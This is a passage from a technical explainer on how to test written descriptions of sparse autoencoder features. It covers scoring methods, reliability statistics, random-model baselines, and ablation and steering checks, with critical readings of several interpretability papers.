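A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Bricken and colleagues use Spearman correlation, which is based on ranks, over 540 tokens per feature. If the model predicts the same value for every token, the correlation is undefined, and they count it as zero.

A description that is too broad can still get a high simulation score. A July 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it can still produce a high correlation, because nearly every "stop" in passages that activate the feature follows one of those words. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, but a test with few examples of "won't" would not reveal that.

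Detection asks only for a yes or no on each whole passage. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. With yes-or-no answers it reduces to

AUC = (1 + h − f) / 2

where h is the share of activating passages that the model accepts and f is the share of inactive passages that it accepts. Guessing gives 0.5. Since the model never has to find the right token, "chess notation" could score well for a feature that fires only on the full stops after move numbers. Random inactive passages are also easy to reject, so "chess" and "chess notation" might get the same score.

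Fuzzing tests a description by asking a model whether the right tokens in a passage are marked. EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, and marked five correctly and two at random. A model that approved every marking would be right on 50 of the 70 passages, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect markings, would be 50%, which shows that it had learned nothing from the description. EleutherAI found on inspection that its own scoring model failed almost completely on the incorrectly marked passages.

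A description can score well on fuzzing even if it omits the context in which the feature fires. If a feature fires on "the" only in text about machine learning, the description "the word 'the'" is enough to judge whether the right words are marked, because all the passages come from text that activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues point out that this description should do worse on detection, so it makes sense to report both scores.

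Purity, as used by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, starts from the description and then looks at the activations. The scoring model rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 according to how clearly it expresses the described concept, and the researchers discard the 1s. They rank the remaining passages by the feature's activation and calculate the average precision:

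AP = (1/P) Σ (share of fitting passages from the top of the ranking down to this one)

The sum runs over the P fitting passages. If the first, second and fourth of five passages fit, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. The score falls when unrelated passages activate the feature more strongly than fitting ones. But the description "text" would get a perfect score for any feature, because every passage fits it. A random ranking would score roughly the share of passages that fit, so a purity of 0.6 means little unless the report gives that share. Discarding the 1s also removes the borderline cases, which for many features are the weak activations.

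Paulo and colleagues compared automated scores with the human grades for 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With so few descriptions, fuzzing's lead is uncertain, and the difference between simulation and detection means nothing. The methods differ much more clearly in cost. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B, using 100 passages per feature, costs $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing, and $3,600 or $18,700 with simulation, depending on whether the researcher has access to the scoring model's token probabilities. At those prices, repeating a detection test five times for one feature costs about three cents.

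### Keeping the test separate from the writing

A description can fit the passages used to write it and fail on others, so the test needs passages that were held out from the writing. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 49 examples for writing each description and up to 60 different ones for testing it. They ran the test in a new conversation, shuffled the passages, and removed the activations and the labels for each passage's activation interval. They also held out some of the tokens that a feature promotes. Claude saw the ten most promoted tokens when writing the description, and the test mixed the next fifty with fifty random ones. Claude classified 74% of these tokens correctly on average for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

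Claude sometimes failed to mark off its final description, so the scoring step received Claude's full reasoning, which could include specific words that activate the feature. This happened for 13% of features and 19% of neurons. Since it happened more often with neurons, it probably doesn't explain why features scored higher, but it could inflate an individual feature's score. A report can guard against this by printing the exact text the scoring model received.

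Choosing between descriptions by their test scores also leaks test data into the choice, which tends to inflate the chosen description's score. Suppose someone writes ten descriptions, each of which would be right on 70% of passages in the long run, and tests each on 20 passages. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 85%. Choosing the description on one set of passages and reporting its score on another avoids this.

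Papers don't always make clear whether the test passages were separate from the examples shown to the explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues call their test passages held-out, but describe both the explainer's examples and the activating passages used for detection as the ten with the strongest activations. Readers can't tell whether the two sets overlapped.

### Why the mix of passages matters

Most tests use a much higher proportion of activating passages than ordinary text contains, because a random sample would include almost none. This makes testing practical, but some of the resulting numbers apply only to that mix of activating and non-activating passages.

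Suppose that a scoring model with a description correctly accepts 90% of the tokens on which a feature is active and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. If d is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, the share of accepted tokens on which it is really active is

h·d / (h·d + f·(1 − d))

On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the share of accepted tokens that are active is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 95%. But the invented chess feature is active on only one token in 10,000. In its corpus of 100 million tokens, the model would accept 9,000 active tokens and about 5 million inactive ones, so the share falls to about 0.2%. The AUC is 0.925 in both cases because it depends only on h and f.

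Papers that treat the description as a classifier call this share precision, but in the terms of the chess example it is sensitivity, with the scoring model deciding which tokens fit the description. A reported "95% precision" could therefore mean either quantity, measured on either an artificial mix or real text.

Testing whole passages instead of single tokens helps a little. At most 0.32% of 32-token passages would contain a token on which the chess feature is active. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, at most about 5% of the passages the model flags would contain one. For 95% of flagged single tokens to be active, the false-alarm rate would have to be below five in a million, and showing that would take more than 600,000 inactive tokens without one false alarm. A test with 20 random inactive passages is far too small. Even if the model rejects all 20, a false-alarm rate of 14% remains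 plausible.

The solution is to report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the feature's density separately. Readers can then calculate the share for any mix they choose, and see when the false-alarm rate is based on too few passages for the result to be reliable.

### Importance scoring and importance sampling

Bricken and colleagues tried a correction called importance scoring, which weights each token in the test to match its frequency in real text. Their test had 60 examples of nine tokens each. Ten of the examples were random, so their 90 tokens had a weight of 1, while each of the other 450 tokens had a weight no greater than the feature's density. For a feature with a density of 0.001, those 450 tokens together make up less than half a percent of the total weight, and even less for rarer features.

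Because a feature rarely fires on random text, these weights reward predicting zero nearly everywhere and heavily penalise a few false alarms. Many features scored near zero. Neurons' scores fell less, and Bricken and colleagues suggest this is because neurons fire on more of the random text, which tests their descriptions on both active and inactive tokens. The weights are right for estimating performance on ordinary text, but ten random examples contain too little information about a rare feature.

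Importance sampling changes which items get into the test as well as their weights. It picks informative items more often than chance would, and then weights each one by how much less often a uniform draw would have picked it. If p(x) is an item's probability in a uniform draw, q(x) its probability in the actual draw, and g(x) the rating, the estimated average rating over the corpus is

(1/n) Σ g(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

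The method is especially useful for human ratings, which are slow and expensive. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much chess notation the invented feature misses, and people have to identify the notation. Only 8,000 of the corpus's 100 million tokens are chess notation, so raters would have to label about 1.4 million random tokens to find 114 of them. If a filter that takes little compute flags 20,000 tokens, including 7,600 of the 8,000, then labelling 300 random flagged tokens would yield about 114 chess tokens. That is enough to estimate the share on which the feature is active to within a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

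That estimate covers only the chess notation that the filter finds. To check the rest, the raters could label another 300 tokens from the unflagged text, but each of those would stand for about 333,000 tokens, compared with 67 for a flagged one. They would almost certainly find no chess, but a single chess token would raise the estimated total from about 7,600 to 341,000. A report that uses importance sampling should therefore describe the filter and give the largest weight of any labeled token. The filter shouldn't rely on the feature's own activation, because the chess tokens that the feature misses would then all be in the unflagged text, which is sampled thinly.

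### Testing the scores themselves

If someone repeats the scoring with equally reasonable choices, the result should be similar. Van der Ben and colleagues checked this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, on SAEs for two language models: Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They chose features at random, aimed for about 250 active ones per experiment, and varied one part of the procedure at a time:

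- the corpus: the Pile (the mixed collection on which both SAEs were trained), general web text from C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub
- the draw: five random sets of ten passages, all taken from a pool of the 100 strongest
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

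ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose that features' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and that repeated scores for any one feature have a standard deviation of 0.1. The ICC is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If the features' long-run scores differed by only 0.05, the same noise would give an ICC of 0.2. A low ICC can therefore mean that the scores are noisy, or that the test barely separates the features. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values from 0.75 good. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

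| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Apart from fuzzing, the scores are fairly stable when only the wording changes. This result may slightly overstate their stability, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC on Pythia stayed near 0.8 or above for simulation and detection but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

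Drawing new passages changes the score much more. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws led to the same printed description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Similar descriptions can therefore get different scores, and here the differences must come from the test passages or the scoring.

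### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Detection shows how an average can hide instability. Across the five draws on Pythia, the average score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the ICC was only 0.18. To see whether the same features come out on top, van der Ben and colleagues take the k best features from two runs, A and B, and compute the Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. They divide it by the overlap expected by chance among N features, and call the result lift:

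lift = (|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|) / (k / (2N − k))

For detection on Pythia, the top-ten lists from different draws had an average lift of 2.1, or about one shared feature. On Apertus, the lift was 1.0, which is what chance would give. A list of the ten best-scoring features from a single draw would therefore be almost entirely different with another draw.

Part of the reason is that the test is coarse. It uses ten activating and ten inactive passages with yes-or-no answers, so one changed answer moves the detection score by 0.05. The standard deviation between features within a draw was also only about 0.05. Many features must therefore be tied or one answer apart, so no ranking could be stable. More test passages would probably help.

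For simulation, even the averages are unstable, ranging from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus. Something common to each draw apparently affected all the features at once, because chance variation in individual features would mostly average out over the 239 Pythia features and 159 Apertus features. The draws also ranked in the same order on both models, with the third highest and the fifth lowest. A shared random seed may have picked the same positions in the pool of 100 passages for every feature.

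The formula used for draws counts such shared shifts as noise within each feature, so they contribute to the near-zero ICCs. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shifts would raise the ICC for simulation to only about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. A shift that moves every feature equally also can't change the rankings, yet the lift for the top ten was still below 1 on both models. Simulation was therefore unreliable in this experiment even without the shifts.

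It is less clear whether simulation is this unreliable in general. Van der Ben and colleagues define it as predicting an activation for each token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. If they used that prompt to produce the scores, each correlation may be based on only a few passages. With ten pairs of unrelated numbers, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.33, so large swings would be unsurprising. Bricken and colleagues' token-by-token version, with 540 predictions, could well be steadier.

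Fuzzing did poorly, but there was little for the ICC to detect, because the average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing was the automated score that agreed best with human raters. As van der Ben and colleagues advise, the version they tested shouldn't be used alone, but their result isn't a reason to abandon fuzzing altogether.

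### Differences between SAEs

Researchers often use these scores to decide which kind of SAE learns the most interpretable features. Van der Ben and colleagues scored three kinds and found that, for all four scores on both models, the kind of SAE accounted for less variance than corpus, draw, explainer and wording combined. For simulation on Pythia, their appendix attributes 50% of the variance to the draw, 38% to the corpus and 2% to the kind of SAE. The main text instead gives 59% for the draw and under 7% for the kind of SAE, but the conclusion is the same.

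The design partly determines the result of this comparison, since it compares the sum of four sources with one, and the corpora range from web text to code. The closest case is detection on Apertus, where the kind of SAE accounts for 15%, more than the explainer (9%) or the wording (13%) alone. The paper calls all differences between SAEs on Apertus small, but its published averages and standard deviations imply that BatchTopK and Matryoshka differ by at least half a standard deviation on detection. BatchTopK did better on detection and worse on simulation, which supports the paper's warning that which SAE does best depends on the score.

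Noise in individual feature scores also matters less when comparing SAEs than when reporting on a single feature. If each feature's score has an independent error of 0.3, the average over 250 features has an error of only about 0.02. Two SAEs tested with the same procedure can therefore have reliably different averages even if their individual feature scores are unreliable. Comparisons between papers are riskier because a different corpus or scoring prompt can shift all the scores together.

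### The stability check and the checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with different draws, or while varying another factor, before interpreting the scores. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift of the top features is at least 2. The lift threshold is very lenient. With 240 features, two top-ten lists that share only one feature have a lift above 2, so the scores can pass even when nine of the top ten features change. The number of shared features is easier to interpret correctly than the lift.

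They also propose a minimum reporting checklist:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how they were selected |
| Draws | Number of independent draws; if only one, state this as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | ICC, lift of the top features, or both |

All five fields are worth having, but reproducing a score also requires knowing the scoring model, the scoring prompt, the number and type of inactive passages, and whether the test passages were separate from the explainer's examples. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scoring models give lower scores, and the base-rate calculation shows how much the inactive passages can matter.

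The researchers acknowledge limits to their results. They used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and their variance estimates are approximate because they didn't test every combination of choices. They studied whether a score repeats (reliability), not whether it measures interpretability (validity). A score can repeat perfectly and still be wrong. For example, a randomised model's features can score well because each fires on a single token.

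Some variation between corpora is also legitimate. One Pythia feature got descriptions about bacteria and infections on the Pile and about computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, and both descriptions may capture part of a broader feature for viruses and infection. A feature can also score badly on a corpus that contains little of what it responds to. Low agreement between corpora is therefore a reason to read the passages, since it is much less likely to be noise than low agreement between draws from the same corpus.

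Averaging over several draws reduces that noise. If one draw has reliability R and the errors are independent, the average of k draws has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For detection on Pythia, where R is 0.18, averaging five draws would raise the reliability to about 0.52, and averaging fourteen would raise it to about 0.75. On Apertus, where R is 0.07, five draws would raise it to only 0.28. For simulation, where R is close to zero, averaging a few draws would hardly raise it at all, and it would be better to change the test. A report on a single feature can at least list the score from every draw, so that readers don't mistake a lucky score for a typical one.

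## Showing that the pattern belongs to the model

A description can score well on every draw and still give little information about the model. The pattern it describes may come from the corpus, from the person who reads the examples, or from chance. It may also be one that an SAE would find in any network that processes text, even an untrained one.

### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meanings in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For each sentence they took 768 numbers from that layer, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model:

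| Corpus | Kind of text | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wiki | A random part of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Books | Online novels | 198,085 |

On QQP, the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 include three that ask what a song means. On QNLI, they include sentences that open with a date and report an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. On Books, they include sentences in which characters take a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone who searched only one of these corpora would have found good examples for a description that fails on the other two. Neuron 221 is fairly typical, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

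They also tested how easily people find patterns in sentences that weren't chosen for a single neuron. For a random direction, they gave the 768 numbers random weights, computed the weighted sum for each sentence, and took the ten sentences with the highest sums. As a baseline, they drew ten sentences at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether it belonged to a neuron, a random direction or the baseline. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

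| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | They disagreed | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were also about equally strong for neurons and random directions, covering on average 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 5.1 for the random sets that had a pattern. With so few sets, neurons could be up to 20 percentage points more or less likely than random directions to show a pattern. But about four times in five, a random direction produced a pattern that both annotators saw, so finding one is poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

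### Why random directions look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the corpora, the layout of BERT's internal activity and the annotators. The four corpora occupy different regions of that activity, and a linear classifier can predict a sentence's corpus with high accuracy. The sentences that score highest along any direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

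The researchers also compared the activations of the top ten sentences between pairs of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten from one corpus were stronger than all ten from the other. Some of the conflicting meanings may therefore come from comparing a neuron's strong activations with its weaker ones. Readers could check this if the paper printed the activations. The difference in strength can't explain the conflicts where the ranges overlapped.

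BERT places similar sentences close together, which helps explain why there are patterns at all. If one sentence scores highly along a direction, its neighbours tend to as well, so the top ten can be a single cluster. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among the top ten with the similarities between each of them and its nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two distributions overlapped by an average of 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are tiny, so they only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from such clusters.

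A few odd sentences also appear repeatedly. The 1% of QQP sentences that lie farthest from the rest fill 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appears in the top ten of 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 1% or even 10% didn't remove the illusion. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since the number of patterns they found per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6.

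BERT does have directions with a consistent meaning, but lists of top sentences are a bad way to find them. The researchers sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders meet this test, so chance alone would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs in a single corpus. The observed rate within a single corpus was 23% to 30%. For about 1.6% of pairs, the word's frequency rose steadily in all four corpora or fell steadily in all four. If the corpora were unrelated, their separate rates imply that only about 0.06% of pairs would agree in this way.

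SAE features have some protection against this illusion because a feature may not activate at all on a corpus that lacks the pattern it responds to, whereas every BERT neuron has a top ten in every corpus. The protection fails when the feature also activates weakly on something else. Suppose the invented chess feature activates weakly on product codes, and someone searches a corpus of parts catalogues that contains no chess. The strongest examples would all be product codes, and "product codes" would look like an excellent description.

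### A second corpus and random directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend running such experiments on several datasets. For a feature report, the researcher should write the description using the first corpus and then test it, unchanged, on a different kind of text. The test should use the same activation bands in absolute units, because if each corpus has its own quantiles, the strongest tenth may mean activations above 5 in one and above 0.5 in the other.

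What the result means depends on the number of active tokens in each band. If the invented chess feature has 40 activations above 5 in a collection of forum posts, and 38 are chess notation, the description also fits these posts. If 30 of the 40 are crossword clues, the description needs to change. If there are no activations above 5, the posts don't test the description at that strength, and the researcher needs another corpus.

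A random-direction control for an SAE feature takes four steps:

1. Draw a random direction in the same layer and compute its strength on every token in the corpus.
2. Set everything below a threshold to zero, choosing the threshold so that the direction is active on the same share of tokens as the feature, here 0.01%.
3. Draw examples, write a description and score it in exactly the same way as for the feature.
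4. Repeat with more random directions and report all the scores.

Without the threshold, a random direction might be active on half of all tokens, and nearly any feature would look better. A feature no different from 19 random directions would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them. This assumes that the researcher didn't choose the feature for its score. A feature chosen as the best of 100 should score higher than the best of 100 random directions.

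### Models with random weights

A random direction in a trained model can still reflect what the model has learned. To remove that learning, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the weights' values but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model and scored the SAE's features with the same automated method. The median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one.

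The researchers called a feature "single token" if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from the top activation interval. The shuffled model had more of these features than the trained model, for tokens such as "span", "file" and the full stop, and they often fired on the same token even at their weakest. Such features are easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, while the shuffled model's did about as well as the trained model's mixed neurons. The trained model also scored higher when features were rated by hand, partly because the rubric gives points for sensible promoted tokens and the shuffled model earned none.

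Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on larger models, the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four variants:

- all the weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as in each original matrix
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the model
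- the model's actual weights from before training began
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a token never looks the same twice

They drew 100 features at random from each SAE and scored their descriptions by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the right tokens are marked. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version fed noise scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

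The noise variant suggests an explanation because, unlike the randomised models, it doesn't give each token a consistent vector. Random layers transform that vector but don't erase it, so an SAE can learn a feature for the token. The researchers also use toy models to show that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their input, and perhaps add to it, but they leave open which effect matters more.

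Heap and colleagues write that automated scores in Bricken and colleagues' work distinguished effectively between random and trained one-layer models. But the appendix to that work reports a higher median score for the shuffled model than for the trained one, so the two studies agree more than Heap and colleagues' description suggests.

They did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens a feature fires on. Let pᵥ be the share of a feature's activation, within its top examples, that falls on token v. The entropy of those shares, in bits, is

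H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models. It was generally lower in randomised models and did not rise in the same way, which is consistent with features that respond to single tokens. Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, because a feature that fires on "the" only in text about machine learning also has an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context.

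How well random models do also depends on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Their explanation is that many concepts in language correspond to rare words, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't have to be rare in the data.

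### What the random baselines show about SAEs

It is also possible to keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) constrained SAEs so that their directions barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Each control replaces a different part of the process with something random:

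| What is random | If the result is as good as the real one |
|---|---|
| The passages shown | People find such patterns in any text from this corpus |
| The direction | Many directions in this model look meaningful |
| The model's weights | The score doesn't show that the model learned the pattern |
| The SAE's directions | The score doesn't show that training the SAE found the right directions |

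These results don't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and Heap and colleagues say they make no such claim. The scores for random models aren't mistakes either, since "fires on the token 'span'" can accurately describe a feature in a shuffled model. But that description's high score isn't evidence that the model has learned a concept.

A report that makes claims about a whole dictionary should therefore also give its scores for an SAE trained the same way on a randomised copy of the model. An easier check for a single feature is to compare its description with a lookup table that predicts the feature's average activation for each token and ignores the context. If the table predicts the invented chess feature's activations as well as "chess notation" does, the feature may just be responding to tokens such as "f3" wherever they occur.

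### Logit weights

Sensible effects on the model's output are better evidence that a pattern belongs to the model, because the SAE isn't trained on those effects. If a feature that fires on Arabic script also makes Arabic script more likely to come next, the SAE can't have learned that connection from its training objective.

Logit weights estimate this effect from the model's weights alone, as vocabulary projection does. A logit is the score that the model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Bricken and colleagues calculate a feature's effect on the logits by multiplying its decoder direction dᵢ by a series of matrices:

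logit weights = dᵢ · W_down · π · L · W_unembed

1. W_down carries the direction from the neurons into the residual stream.
2. π subtracts the mean and L rescales the entries by fixed amounts. Together they approximate the model's normalisation step.
3. W_unembed turns the result into one number for every token in the vocabulary.
4. The researchers then shift all the numbers so that their median is zero. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

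Multiplying a logit weight by the feature's activation gives the approximate change in that token's logit. Suppose the invented chess feature has a logit weight of 0.5 for "e5" and an activation of 6. It adds 3 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of "e5" by about 20 if nothing else changes. That would raise a probability of 10% to 69%, but a probability of one in a million to only about 20 in a million.

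Most of the Arabic feature's logit weights are close to zero. A small, separate group of much higher weights belongs to Arabic characters and tokens that form parts of them. The matching feature in the researchers' second model also has high weights for these tokens, but its weights near zero have little relation to those in the first model. The researchers suspect that the weights near zero are mostly interference from other features with overlapping directions. A histogram of all the logit weights is therefore more informative than a list of the top ten tokens, because it shows whether those ten are separate from the rest.

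Logit weights can overstate a feature's effect in three ways. The weights may be too small to matter at the activations that occur in practice, the feature may fire only where other features make the promoted tokens very unlikely, or the approximation of the normalisation step may be poor. In models with more layers, logit weights also leave out what the later layers do with the feature.

The automated test of promoted tokens provides this kind of evidence for many features. Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for features (median 74%) and 58% for neurons (median 53%). The median for the shuffled model was 50%, no better than guessing. The test therefore separates the trained model from the shuffled one, which the activation scores failed to do. But Claude had seen the ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the description, so it may have succeeded partly because the next fifty resemble the first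 ten.

### Switching a feature off

An ablation tests what a feature contributes on real text. Bricken and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. Run a passage through the model up to the layer that the SAE was trained on.
2. Use the SAE to compute the feature's activation fᵢ(x) on each token.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution at every token, replacing x with x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ.
4. Run the rest of the model and record how the log-probability of each token in the passage changes.

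Subtracting the feature's contribution from the activity x leaves the rest of x unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the researchers had replaced x with the SAE's whole reconstruction, they couldn't have separated the feature's effect from that of the reconstruction error.

The effect of the ablation appears one token after the activation. If the invented chess feature is active on "N" in "Nf3", ablating it changes the prediction of "f3". If the probability of "f3" fell from 40% to 20%, the model's loss on that token would rise by ln 2, about 0.69.

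In a short passage where the Arabic feature was active on every token, ablating it made all the Arabic tokens harder to predict and the full stop easier. Over a wider range of activations, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks, which is unsurprising because Arabic shares these marks with other scripts. Both results fit the feature's description.

### Pinning a feature high

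Pinning, a form of steering, tests what a feature can make the model write. The researcher chooses a prompt with a predictable continuation, holds the feature at a high value regardless of the text, and lets the model continue. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to the highest activation they had observed and used the numbers from 1 to 10 as the prompt. This is a good prompt because nothing in it suggests Arabic. They report that the text generated with pinned features matches their interpretations of those features.

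Ablation and pinning can give different results that are both correct. Pinning the invented chess feature at 10 might make the model write chess moves, while ablating it in real game records changes almost nothing because other features supply the same information. These results would show that the feature can make the model write chess notation, but not that the model depends on it to do so.

### When activations don't predict an effect

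Researchers often find features for a task by looking for activations associated with some behaviour, and then intervene on those features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests whether the scores used to find features also predict the effects of intervening on them. The scores studied are correlations, rank tests, linear-probe coefficients and a feature-importance method called FDFI. None of them measures how well a written description fits a feature.

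An example from the paper shows why such scores can fail. Suppose that two entries in a model's activity are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it has no effect, and no amount of ordinary text would reveal this. The researchers prove this more generally for any statistic calculated only from activations and outputs on natural prompts. Automated scores for descriptions seem to have the same limitation, since they also use only natural activations.

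The alternative is to calculate the effect from the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activity. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to the activity and ∇F is the gradient of the output, the estimated effect is

α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. The estimate is exact only for very small changes, so the researchers also carried out the interventions and measured their effects.

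They used four pairs of a model and an SAE, built on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. For directions that FDFI selected, the median effect calculated from the gradient was only 3% to 5% of what a linear probe implied. For features chosen by their probe coefficients, the median measured effect of small steering steps was less than 1% of the coefficient.

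When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases where ablation had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe could score below chance because a prediction of no change counted as an error, and it read only the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change for about 30% to 37% of the FDFI-selected features, although the gradient predicted a real effect. Almost all of these features never fire on the last token. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

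The scores were also poor at picking the most effective feature. FDFI ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 3 of 28 comparisons, the probe coefficient in 1, and the gradient estimate in 16. FDFI did better at choosing groups of features. On average, groups chosen by the gradient estimate had larger ablation effects in three of the four models, and FDFI's did in Gemma 2 2B.

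Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first barely changed this probability, even though it altered the activity four times as much as ablating the feature ranked 23rd. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability to 40.3%, so that feature had been lowering it. The researchers say they chose this example after seeing their overall results, and it was the only case that met their selection rule. Because they disclose this, readers can treat the example as an illustration and rely on the overall results for evidence.

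### A perfect match that never fires

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compared features' directions with their behaviour in a small artificial model whose true concepts are known. The model compresses 32 concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal matched each concept to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counted the concept as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. He then checked whether the matched feature fired when the concept was present.

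The abstract says that up to 77% of recovered features in a deliberately degraded SAE never fired, but that figure is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, whether or not they were recovered. Only about 11% of the concepts had passed the 0.90 threshold in that SAE, so most of the 17 can't have been recovered, and the paper names only one that was. In a more careful re-run, 3 of the 18 features that passed the threshold in the degraded SAE never fired, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Between the two runs, the share of concepts that passed in the degraded SAE rose from about 11% to 82%. Bal attributes this to the new procedure training to different weights, but a change this large means the exact rates deserve little trust.

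The failures in the well-trained SAE occurred because the model had stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learned one feature for each such line, and a feature can only have positive activations, so it fires for one concept and never for its opposite. The matching ignored the sign, so both concepts seemed to have a feature, with cosine similarities above 0.999.

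Ablating the feature has no effect on the concept on its negative side, because the feature is already off. But setting the feature to a negative value strongly raises that concept in the output, affecting it up to 310 times as much as the average other concept. Steering results alone would therefore have supported a label that is wrong about when the feature fires. Counting how often the feature fires on text that contains the concept should come before any more elaborate test.

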